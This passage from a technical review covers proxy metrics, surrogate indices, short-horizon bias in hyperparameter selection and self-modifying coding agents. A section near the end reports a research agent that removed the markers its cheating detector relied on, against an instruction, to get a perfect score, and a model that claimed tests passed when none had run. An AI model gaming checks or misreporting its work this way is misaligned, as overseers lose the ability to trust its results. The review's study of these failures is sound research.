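for people with that person's characteristics. This is the threshold above, applied to one kind of person at a time.

Much of their work deals with missing long-term outcomes, which they estimate from people with the same characteristics, treatment and early result whose outcomes are known. An early result that correlates with the outcome makes the estimate more precise. The method assumes that, among such similar people, the chance that an outcome is missing does not depend on what the outcome is. Its estimates for the missing users would be too favourable if the software company's unhappiest users left without any early sign of trouble.

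The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of being followed to the end. A new training plan violates this assumption because the company has no outcomes for it during the first month. Until then, a weighted sum can score the plan only with a substitute for Y. Wu and colleagues tested their method on data from a home-visiting programme for children and a job-training programme, but they had to simulate the long-term outcomes, so their tests are no evidence that the assumptions hold in practice.

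### The price of a high weight

A slow outcome is often noisy, so setting w close to 1 is not necessarily safe. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023), a paper on online experiments, points out that noise in the estimated effect on a long-term metric makes it hard to tell whether a proxy really moves with that metric or only shares its random errors.

An invented example shows how this noise affects a loop. Suppose each comparison measures a change's effect on the proxy with a standard error of 0.1 and its effect on the outcome with a standard error of 0.4, and the errors are independent. The standard error of J is then

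√[(1 − w)² × 0.1² + w² × 0.4²]

Two changes each add 0.3 to the proxy, but one lowers the outcome by 0.1 and the other raises it by 0.1. The loop accepts any change whose measured effect on J is positive.

| Outcome weight | Standard error of J | Chance of accepting the harmful change | Chance of accepting the helpful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 69% | 83% |
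| 0.8 | 0.32 | 48% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |

A weight of 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.75, so the harmful change has a negative expected score. The loop still accepts it almost half the time, and it also rejects a third of the helpful changes. To accept the helpful change 95% of the time at this weight, the company would need about 15 times as much data for each comparison and would have to wait a month for each result.

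The best compromise depends on how much data a loop can collect. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) defines the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome. With independent measurement error, this equals

alignment × √[signal / (signal + noise)]

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies from one change to another, and noise is the variance of the measurement error. Suppose one metric has an alignment of 0.9 but nine times as much noise as signal, while another has an alignment of only 0.5 but equal noise and signal. Their qualities are 0.28 and 0.35, so the second metric is the better guide despite its lower alignment. With 100 times as much data, the qualities become 0.86 and 0.50, and the first metric is better.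 By the same reasoning, the outcome should get less weight in a small trial than in a large one.

### A floor under one measure

Instead of choosing a weight, developers can maximise one measure and set a minimum for the other:

maximise P, subject to Y ≥ f

or the reverse. This prevents a failure that the weighted sum allows, since no gain in the proxy, however large, can make up for an outcome below f.

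A floor can also select compromises that no weight would. Suppose three training plans have these scores for proxy and outcome: (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). The middle plan scores 0.4 on the weighted sum J whatever the weight, but one of the others always scores at least 0.5, so maximising J never selects the middle plan. Maximising the proxy with an outcome floor of 0.3 does select it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the weighted sum in *Learning the Optimal Policy for Balancing Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards*. Their method divides the possible trade-offs into regions and searches each one. They compared it with the weighted sum 20 times on the two datasets that Wu and colleagues used, again with simulated outcomes. Their method had the higher equally weighted average of short-term and long-term gains in 17 comparisons, though the weighted sum had the best single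 result on one of the datasets.

Floors are also easier to interpret than weights. A manager may not know whether w should be 0.6 or 0.8, but may well know the worst short-term result the company can accept. Yang, Liu and colleagues derive the floor that each set of weights implies. On the home-visiting data, moving all the weight from the short-term to the long-term reward lowered the implied short-term floor from 0.82 to 0.52. They also warn that a badly chosen floor may leave no acceptable policy.

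If each new version may be at most 0.1 worse than the one it replaces, ten accepted changes can lower the outcome by 1. A floor fixed relative to the original version prevents losses from accumulating this way. Noise can also let candidates pass when their true outcomes are below the floor. If a loop tests 20 candidates whose true outcomes are all one standard error below the floor, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 97%. Requiring a margin above the floor reduces this risk but excludes more good candidates.

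A related method counts the proxy reward only when the slower objective reaches a set level. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) applied it to language models on multi-step tasks. When the researchers simply added rewards for individual steps to the reward for the final result, total reward kept rising during training while the share of tasks completed kept falling. Gating the step rewards prevented this. But the gate depends on the final result, so the method is better suited to tasks that finish during training than to outcomes that take a month.

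### Predicting the outcome with a surrogate index

A surrogate index addresses the delay directly. It is a prediction of the long-term outcome from several short-term measurements, fitted on past data:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

S stands for the early measurements, called surrogates, and X for what was known about each person before the trial. The software company could use old records to learn how first-week activity relates to usefulness over a month. It would then give some users a new plan for a week, calculate the index for each, and compare their average index with that of users on the current plan.

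Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, tested the idea on GAIN, a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers fitted an index on data from three other places, without using Riverside's later results. With a year and a half of early data, the index predicted an average gain of 6.1 points. The raw gain during that year and a half was higher, at 11.7 points, because the programme's effect later faded. With only the first three months of data, the index predicted far too small a gain, 1.1 points.

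An index can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out variation that the early measurements don't explain. In Riverside, the index's standard error was about half that of the nine-year result. The index is therefore an attractive replacement for Y in a weighted sum, since it removes much of the noise and nearly all of the delay.

These advantages depend on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Once X is known, the choice of who receives the new plan is unrelated to how they would have fared under either plan. Random assignment guarantees this.
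- **Surrogacy.** Once S and X are known, knowing which plan a person received gives no further information about the outcome. Every effect of the plan on the outcome must therefore show up in the early measurements.
- **Comparability.** The same early measurements predict the same outcome in the past data and in the new trial, and the past data include cases like the new ones.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that surrogacy requires a stable relation between early and late results across the plans within a trial, while comparability requires it across trials. Athey and colleagues show that the data used to build and apply an index cannot reveal a violation of either assumption. The past data contain outcomes but no record of the new plan, and the trial of that plan has no outcomes yet. Once the outcomes arrive, the company can check whether the plan still predicts them after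 accounting for the early measurements.

### Why optimisation breaks the index

An index that predicted well for ordinary plans can fail for plans chosen to raise it. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index based on clicks, built from data on informative advertisements, where people who click often go on to buy. This index would give a high score to a clickbait advertisement that creates no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website would reduce the error, because clickbait raises clicks more easily than it holds attention. But a loop that tries hundreds of changes may eventually find some that raise both clicks and time spent without raising sales.

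The true effect of a change is the effect that the index captures plus any effect that bypasses the early measurements. A loop that selects on the index optimizes only the first part. If developers are confident that the second part is at most c in either direction, and the other assumptions hold, the true effect lies within c of the index estimate. For example, if the index gain is 0.2 and c is 0.05, the true gain is between 0.15 and 0.25. Athey and colleagues prove that if the second part has no limit and the outcome can take any value, the data cannot rule out any true effect, including a large harmful one.

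Comparability weakens as the loop moves away from the plans in the past data, because the index must then predict outcomes from combinations of early results that were rare or absent there. Refitting the index on recent outcomes helps, but those outcomes always come from versions earlier than the current one.

Hidden causes can break surrogacy even if the early measurements capture every effect of a plan. For example, users who need a coding assistant more than others may both use it heavily in the first week and stay with it. The past data then make heavy early use look more valuable than it is, and the index overrates plans that increase early use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that engagement could rise while retention falls. Random assignment in the new trial does not remove this error, because the error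 comes from the past data. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a correction for such hidden causes.

Despite these problems, an index can still be useful for choosing between options. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used one to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should receive discounts. They predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading habits. Once the long-term results were known, the policy based on predictions had done about as well as a policy based on those results, and better than one based on short-term proxies. The researchers also kept assigning some offers at random so they could update the policy later. But the offers were mostly variations on a price cut, and there were only two experiments. A loop that keeps inventing new kinds of change would be a much harder test of the index.

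### The surrogate paradox

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* illustrates the surrogate paradox with a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are dangerous abnormal heart rhythms. People with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced the arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

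A proxy can therefore be right about individual cases and still rank the options backwards. Here is an invented example with two training plans for the coding assistant, where each user has either a good or a poor first week and usefulness over the month is scored out of 100:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a good first week | 40% | 80% |
| Monthly usefulness after a good first week | 80 | 70 |
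| Monthly usefulness after a poor first week | 60 | 40 |
| Average monthly usefulness | 68 | 64 |

Under both plans, users who have a good first week get more from the assistant over the month. Plan B produces twice as many good first weeks, so it scores higher on the proxy, but plan A is more useful on average.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out. First, better early results must go with better outcomes. Second, the new plan must not make early results worse at any point in their range. Third, people on the new plan must do at least as well in the end as people on the old plan *with the same early result*. The example meets the first two conditions but fails the third, since plan B's users do worse after a good week and after a poor one. Checking the third condition takes long-term data on the new plan, which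 a fast loop doesn't have.

Developers can at least ask what might cause the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions proposed by the Harvard statistician Tyler VanderWeele. Could the treatment do harm that bypasses the early measure? Could a hidden cause explain why the early measure and the outcome go together? Could the treatment improve the early measure in one group of people, while the measure matters for the outcome only in another? Answering "probably not" to all three is a subjective judgement, but developers have to think about how a change works to make it. Researchers have since looked for conditions that are easier to check. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Yin and colleagues published testable conditions in 2020 that exclude the usual form of the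 paradox.

A direct harm matters more if it grows with the improvement in the proxy. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers a cancer treatment that shrinks tumours but carries a risk of fatal side effects. Greater shrinkage still points to longer survival if the risk is unrelated to how well the treatment works on the tumour, but it may bring no gain in survival if the risk grows in proportion to the benefit. A self-improving loop could have the same problem if the methods that raise its test score most also do the most damage elsewhere.

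Choosing by the proxy can give poor results even when treatment always moves the proxy and the outcome in the same direction. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) considers a budget that allows treatment for only half the population. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Treatment raises the proxy by 1 and the outcome by 3 in the first group, and raises the proxy by 2 and the outcome by 1 in the second. Choosing by the proxy would mean treating the second group, which raises the average outcome across the whole population by 0.5. Treating people at random would raise it by 1, and treating the first group would raise it by 1.5. A laboratory faces the same problem when it has enough computing power to fully train only half of its promising candidates.

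For a training loop, the most relevant evidence is the relation between early and late results across *plans*, because the loop chooses between plans. *Many Hands Make Light Work* describes how to estimate this relation by treating each past experiment as one data point and predicting its long-term result from its short-term ones. This requires at least as many experiments as short-term results used as predictors, and usually many more. A loop produces experiments quickly but rarely runs them long enough to measure their long-term results, so its developers would have to arrange long follow-ups deliberately.

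### Updating the estimate as results arrive

A company that waits a month for an outcome receives some information about it every day. It can keep a running estimate of each plan's outcome and revise it whenever a partial result comes in. In the simplest case, with normally distributed uncertainty, the rule is

new estimate = (m/v + z/e) / (1/v + 1/e)

where m is the current estimate and v its variance, z is the new partial result, and e is the variance of its error as a guide to the final outcome. Each piece of evidence counts in proportion to its precision.

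Suppose the estimate from past plans is 0, with a variance of 1. The first week's result is 2, with an error variance of 3 because one week predicts a month poorly. This raises the estimate only to 0.5. A second, independent result of −1, with an error variance of 1, then lowers it to −0.14. The plan would have been kept if the loop had made its final judgement after one week, and run for the whole month if the loop had waited for the full outcome. With a running estimate, the company can stop the plan as soon as it looks worse than the alternatives.

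Such estimates can also guide what to try next, as in a method called impatient bandits. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) mentions this method among earlier work and also describes research on charging lithium-ion batteries. In that research, a model of how batteries discharge, learned from past data, cut the time needed to evaluate charging methods from 500 days to 16.

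Nam and colleagues study a harder case, where a policy keeps acting after the early measurement. Reminders to exercise, for example, may work at first but later lead people to give up. A surrogate index usually relies on the treatment having ended by the time of the early measurements, as with a completed job training course. Nam and colleagues instead learn to predict a policy's full result from the situations it produces in its first few steps. If a new tutoring program uses hints that no earlier program offered, the prediction can still work as long as the hints lead to situations that appear in the old data. If they lead to entirely new situations, the full result can't be predicted without further assumptions. In simulations of HIV treatment, kidney dialysis and battery charging, their methods predicted long-term results more accurately than earlier methods and were better at identifying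 bad policies early.

A running estimate thus reduces the drawbacks of waiting, but it still depends on past plans being a good guide to new ones. Stopping plans early also leaves later estimates without data on which plans would have recovered from a weak first week. Following a random sample of plans for longer, whatever their early results, would supply this data.

### Training on one signal and accepting on another

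The remaining approach never combines the two measures in one score. The inner loop trains on the proxy, and the outer loop accepts the result only if

H(new) − H(current) > margin

where H is a hidden test or a later measure of the outcome. This makes it harder for the inner loop to exploit the measure that decides what survives. AIDE², with its hidden grade, has this structure. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) develops a related method for services such as recommender systems. Its fast level can learn from plentiful feedback such as clicks, while slower levels use the sparse feedback on long-term goals to choose how the fast level should behave.

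The acceptance test can only filter the changes that the inner loop proposes. If the proxy leads to 100 plans that all harm users, a perfect test will reject them all, and the company will have made no progress. When good changes are rare, many of the changes that an imperfect test accepts can also be bad. Suppose the test passes 80% of real improvements and 5% of everything else. If 39% of the proposals are real improvements, the highest share in Hu and Tang's later rounds, 91% of the accepted changes will be real improvements. If the share is 4%, the lowest in those rounds, only 40% of the accepted changes will be.

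A hidden test also becomes less reliable as it is used repeatedly for selection, and using a later measure reintroduces the delay. The company could provisionally accept changes based on the proxy and undo them if the outcome turns out badly, though it could lose up to a month's work.

### Dropping the proxy altogether

If every use of a proxy leaves some opening for reward hacking, perhaps the loop should select only on real consequences, as Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survival is the Only Reward*. Their system's only selection signal is usable storage space, which an AI agent could use to keep copies of itself and its training data. They argue that exploiting this signal without contributing to survival would use up the storage the agent needs, so such strategies would die out.

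In each round, a seven-billion-parameter language model explores a simulated network of computers, writes code to free up space and runs it. The system later trains the model on the attempts that gained space, giving every step in an attempt equal credit. In one series of models, the average space gained per run in separate tests rose from 5.2 gigabytes for the original model to 18.1 after one round of training and 25.6 after twelve. Most of this increase came in the first round, and later versions did not improve steadily.

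The experiment shows that a model can learn from a single measured consequence without detailed feedback, but not that the method removes the gap between proxy and goal. Storage is the true goal here only because the researchers defined it that way. For anyone who wants useful software, storage would be a poor proxy, since some of the agents' explorations left the simulated network too broken to use. The system could also measure the space gained as soon as the code had run, so the experiment did not involve a delayed outcome. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that money could replace storage, but profits can take much longer to appear and depend on many things besides the agent's actions.

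The main argument for keeping a proxy is that, as Yang, Eckles and colleagues point out, a firm that waits for long-term results can't improve its decisions in the meantime. A proxy can at least help choose which plans deserve a long trial. Suppose the company can run the hourly test on 720 plans but give only ten of them a month-long trial, which it uses to pick the final plan. Suppose also that the proxy and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. The best of ten plans chosen at random would on average be 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, while the best of the ten with the highest proxy scores would be about 2.6 standard deviations better.

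If the correlation were zero, choosing by the proxy would be no better than choosing at random. If it were −0.5, the best of the ten would be only about 0.1 standard deviations better than a typical plan, so the company would do much better by ignoring the proxy.

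## Experiments on choosing training settings by early results

The clearest evidence that a proxy can mislead just because it is measured too early comes from experiments on hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust. In these experiments, the proxy and the outcome are the same measurement, such as a model's error, taken at different times. The proxy therefore measures the right quantity, and no agent is trying to exploit the test. If selection still goes wrong, the cause is timing, perhaps along with chance.

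### The noisy quadratic

A neural network learns through many small updates, each moving its weights in a direction that should lower its error, or loss. The learning rate sets the size of these moves. Each update uses only a small random batch of data, so its direction is noisy. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied a simplified problem in which the loss is shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others.

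Take one direction, with curvature h (how sharply the bowl bends). Let m be the model's average distance from the bottom, v the variance of its position, a the learning rate and s² the variance of the noise. After one update, the new mean and variance are

m′ = (1 − ah)m

v′ = (1 − ah)²v + a²h²s²

The direction adds ½h(m² + v) to the expected loss, apart from a constant that training cannot remove. Up to a point, a higher learning rate reduces the mean faster, but it also adds more noise.

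An invented example has two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and a noise variance of 1 in each. A model has trained for a while at a learning rate of 0.5. In the steep direction, it fluctuates around the minimum with a variance of 1/3, the steady level for this learning rate. In the shallow direction, it is still 10 units from the minimum. The developer can keep the rate at 0.5, cut it to 0.1 now, or cut it only for the last 20 updates.

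| Further updates | Loss, rate kept at 0.5 | Loss, rate cut to 0.1 now | Loss, rate cut for the last 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.53 | – |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

After ten updates, cutting the rate looks like an improvement. It has removed about three-quarters of the loss due to jitter, and the slower progress in the shallow direction has added little loss so far. After about 46 updates, the higher rate has less loss. If the rates never change again, the lower rate has less loss again after about 630 updates, because a rate of 0.5 never gets rid of its jitter. Cutting the rate late is the best plan at both 100 and 200 updates, but a test after ten updates doesn't show this.

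Wu and colleagues call this short-horizon bias. It disappears if all directions have the same curvature and noise. In that case, a greedy rule, which always picks the setting with the lowest expected loss after the next update, gives the best possible learning rates. This is because the expected loss depends only on the model's average squared distance from the minimum, and a smaller distance now always helps later. With unequal curvatures, two models can have the same loss even though one has most of its remaining error in directions that are slow to fix.

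Greedy choice is also optimal without noise if the rule chooses both the learning rate and momentum, a setting that carries part of each move over into the next.

Most neural network training has both noise and very unequal curvatures. On a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions, Wu and colleagues compared a greedy schedule with one optimised for the loss after 250 updates. The greedy schedule ended with a loss of 63.86, the best fixed settings with 42.19, and the optimised schedule with 4.25. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 updates, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate.

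### The same bias in neural networks

Wu and colleagues then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They searched for the best starting learning rate and speed of decay, judging each schedule after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 updates. The decay exponent that looked best at 100 updates was more than 100 times the best one at 20,000. When they ran the schedule chosen at 100 updates for the full 20,000, its final training loss was more than 1,000 times that of the schedule chosen at 20,000. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-update choice was still badly undertrained.

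The researchers also adjusted the settings during training, looking only five updates ahead each time. On both digits and small photographs, the learning rate soon fell to very low values from widely different starting points, and progress became very slow. Overall, short-horizon tuning chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

Using the same batch of data for every update in the short test removes the noise that makes high learning rates harmful. As a result, the rates chosen with this fix erred in the opposite direction and were so high that training became unstable.

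In some early trials, a poor search got stuck at settings that happened to work well. I think this is the most important finding for self-improving loops, because it means a better search can make the final model worse. Wu and colleagues gave their search far more computing power than is practical so that they could attribute any failure to the short horizon rather than a weak search. A developer who upgrades the outer agent without lengthening the test could also end up with a worse final model.

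### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, had introduced a way to tune settings within a single round of training. It trains a population of models in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters. In a typical version:

1. Each model trains for a fixed number of steps.
2. The system measures every model's current performance.
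3. Each model in the bottom 20% discards its weights and hyperparameters and copies those of a random model in the top 20%.
4. The system multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
5. All the models resume training, and the cycle repeats.

The horizon is the interval between selections. Short intervals let the settings change as training proceeds, and this often worked well. With 40 copies of an agent learning to navigate 3D mazes and similar tasks, the best agent averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% under a random search of the same size. In machine translation, the method found a learning-rate schedule much like the one experts had tuned by hand. But Jaderberg and colleagues called the method "inherently greedy" and warned that populations of ten or fewer could get stuck.

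The weakness is clear in image recognition, where good schedules for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keep the learning rate high for much of training. A model whose rate drops early improves immediately, so it is selected and its low rate is copied to other models. Models with high rates then disappear from the population, and none remain to show that a high rate would have been better in the long run. In the noisy quadratic, a developer who cut the rate too soon could raise it again. Population-based training can also raise a rate by chance, but the model with the higher rate is likely to look worse at the next selection, so it may be dropped.

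### Comparing what a model could become

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) introduces FIRE PBT, which splits the population into groups with different selection criteria. One group still selects on current performance. Its parent group is meant to produce weights that will do well after a switch to the first group's settings.

To test this, a separate worker called an evaluator copies the weights of a parent-group model and the hyperparameters of the greedy group's best model, then trains for a while. The method scores the parent-group model by how fast its evaluator improves compared with other evaluators at similar performance. If an evaluator is improving significantly faster than the greedy group's best model, the method copies the evaluator's weights into that model. Larger versions chain several parent groups, each producing weights for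 the next.

The two-direction example shows why this helps. After 40 updates, the loss is 0.50 with the high learning rate and 0.49 with the low rate, so ordinary selection would pick the low rate. But if an evaluator then trained both models at the low rate for 20 more updates, the high-rate model's loss would fall to 0.35, while the low-rate model's would fall only to 0.47.

On ImageNet, Dalibard and Jaderberg ran each method with 50 workers, then trained new networks from scratch with the schedules it had found:

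| Source of the learning-rate schedule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Population-based training | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 76.5% |
| Hand-tuned schedule, with its overall scale chosen by random search | 76.6% |

The method recovered almost everything that greedy selection had lost, but it did not beat human experts. It also assumes that, of two models with similar performance and similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. That is plausible for the learning rate, but some changes could speed up improvement for a while before it stalls.

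FIRE PBT's extra groups and evaluators need a large population. In a later independent comparison with only eight models, it did worst of the five existing population-based methods tested, probably because its groups were too small (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025, *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*).

### Selecting at several speeds

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* that the best way to judge long-term performance is to measure it directly. Their method, MF-PBT, divides 32 agents into four groups of eight. Selection within the four groups happens every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps, respectively.

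Within each group, copies of the top quarter replace the bottom quarter, as in the original method. Better agents from other groups can replace those in the third quarter. If the replacement comes from a slower group, the faster group copies both its weights and its hyperparameters, since the faster group's own selection has probably been too greedy. If it comes from a faster group, the slower group copies only the weights and combines them with the hyperparameters of its own best agent. This keeps an overly low learning rate from spreading to the slower groups.

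Doulazmi and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots learning to move. Their random search trained 32 agents with different fixed settings and without copying between them, so any advantage it had over ordinary population-based training (PBT) must have come from harm done by selection. The table gives average rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
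|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT was ahead of random search on three of the five robots after 50 million steps, but on only one after a billion, so someone who stopped the experiment at 50 million steps would have recommended the wrong method. The most striking result was on Walker2D, where PBT had the higher reward early on but gained almost nothing from the remaining 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its reward.

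PBT could fall behind 32 independent runs even when Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed settings and let selection copy only the weights. This happened because repeatedly copying the early leaders left the population with too little variety. A loop that always builds on its current winner could have this problem even if it never changes the learning rate.

Selecting less often helped, but the best interval varied by task. When all 32 agents used the same interval, results were best with selection every 50 million steps on Humanoid and every 25 million on HalfCheetah. MF-PBT matched or beat the best single interval without anyone having to know it in advance.

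These experiments show that early selection can go badly wrong even when the score is accurate and the goal is right, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Doulazmi and colleagues chose to tune the learning rate and a setting that controls exploration because both are prone to the problem. Early and late results may not conflict for many other changes to a training plan. These studies also use a later measurement of the same score as the outcome, so they cannot detect a model that scores well but serves its users badly.

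### Where the problem stands

Researchers have no general rule for how long to wait before selecting. Chebykin and colleagues found that population-based methods did best on Humanoid with selection intervals of 10% or 33% of the training budget, and on Hopper with 1% or 3%. Their method therefore starts with a short interval and doubles it whenever progress stalls. At each restart, it partly resets the weights and chooses new hyperparameters based on how well the descendants of earlier choices eventually did. Work on agents that rewrite their own code also uses the idea of judging a choice by its descendants.

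Across eight tasks, this method clearly outperformed the older ones when their intervals were untuned. One older method scored slightly higher after tuning, but the difference was not statistically significant and the tuning took four times as much computing power.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied population-based training to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning. Because some settings make training much slower, they compared models after equal amounts of computing time instead of equal numbers of updates. They replaced a model only if it was in the bottom quarter and far behind the leader. A model that was only slightly behind kept its weights and got new settings.

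With well-tuned initial settings, the population's average test accuracy was 77.6%, against 75.4% for eight independent runs. With poor initial settings, the independent runs improved and then collapsed, ending at 40.9%, while the population reached 76.4%. The learning rate rose early in training and fell later, without the immediate cut that harmed the ImageNet runs. Frequent selection can therefore help when the main danger is a failing run. But the independent runs lasted only as long as the population's, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same choices would be best for much longer training.

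In language model pretraining, short tests can favour a warmup that is too short. Warmup is the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found that a longer warmup could give a higher loss early on and a lower one later, even when both runs were stable. In the best runs of 128,000 updates, warmup took 23 to 39% of training.

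They explain this with a noiseless quadratic. In a direction with curvature 1, an update at a learning rate of 1.9 overshoots the minimum and leaves 90% of the error with its sign reversed, while an update at a rate of 1 removes the error. A slow warmup to 1.9 spends more updates at rates near 1, which removes error that would otherwise shrink slowly, but it slows progress in directions with low curvature. This is consistent with the result that greedy choice is optimal without noise, because that result assumes the learning rate and momentum can be chosen freely at every update, which a warmup schedule does not allow.

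The direction of the bias can also vary between studies. Wu and colleagues found that short tests favour learning rates that are too low, but Topollai and Choromanska cite several pretraining studies in which the best peak rate falls as training gets longer. In those cases a short test would favour a rate that is too high. A developer therefore can't correct for short-horizon bias just by raising every learning rate that a short test recommends.

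Topollai and Choromanska instead predict the later ranking. They use three short runs to fit a formula for how the loss depends on warmup and training length, then use the formula to choose the warmup for a long run. In one test, they fitted the formula on the first 50,000 updates and predicted the best warmup for a million. At the highest of three peak learning rates, their choice gave a loss of 3.303, compared with 3.314 for the common practice of spending 10% of training on warmup. At the lowest rate, their choice only matched a short, fixed warmup. The gains are small, but the method extrapolated over a 20-fold increase in training length.

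Short-horizon bias also persists in learned optimizers, small neural networks that replace the usual hand-written rule for updating a model's weights. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to training these optimizers on practice runs that always start from scratch, so much of the computing power goes into the early stages. The paper's method often resumes instead from a saved state, taken at the point where an earlier run reached its lowest loss. To keep training stable, the optimizer first imitates an established one. The resulting optimizer beat the standard optimizers AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still better at 1.3 billion.

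All of these remedies need information about later training, whether from slower groups, saved states or a formula fitted to past curves. Developers can get it fairly easily for a learning rate or a warmup, which they can vary in thousands of similar runs. But a fitted formula, like a surrogate index, may not apply to a new kind of change.

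## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Tuning experiments change a few numbers in a training run, whereas an agent that edits its own program can change in far more ways. The edited program then carries out the next round of editing. A coding test measures how well the current version writes code, but when many rounds remain, it also matters how good that version's descendants will be.

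In the experiments below, the loop changes the harness and leaves the underlying language model fixed. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, selects its input and manages its attempts at a task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's demand for proof with test results. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and builds an archive of its descendants. Each iteration has three steps:

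1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high test scores and few children, but gives every agent some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

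After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in Python software, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the improvement carried over to tests not used in selection. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a smaller gain.

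The archive is meant to preserve agents that look weak but lead to something better. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, a new agent scored below its parent, and a loop that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded it. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, which did worse. But that version always built on its latest working agent, however badly it scored, so the comparison doesn't show that an archive beats building on the best agent so far.

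The design assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding tests is also better at improving itself. In another comparison, the original agent wrote all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests that the evolved agents were better at making improvements than the original, but it does not show that the highest-scoring agent in the archive was the best one to build on.

### An agent that disabled its own check

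Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in the language model. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's program put markers in its log whenever a real tool ran. A scoring function then searched the model's own text for those markers, since any found there were part of an imitation. An agent's score was averaged over three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points.

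Over 150 iterations, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by making real progress on reducing invented tool calls. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, although the model could still invent tool calls. That agent had removed the code that wrote the markers the scoring function used to detect them, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone.

Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring function from the agents during self-modification. They saw this kind of hacking more often when the function was visible, though they give no rates. Hiding the function could not prevent the hacking because the agents still controlled the evidence that the function read.

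It is unclear whether the model meant to evade the check. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", so the model may have been tidying the log. Either way, the agent with the broken check outscores the one that made real progress, so it is more likely to become a parent.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question the assumption that a high-scoring agent is a good parent. Their system, HGM, evaluates a whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

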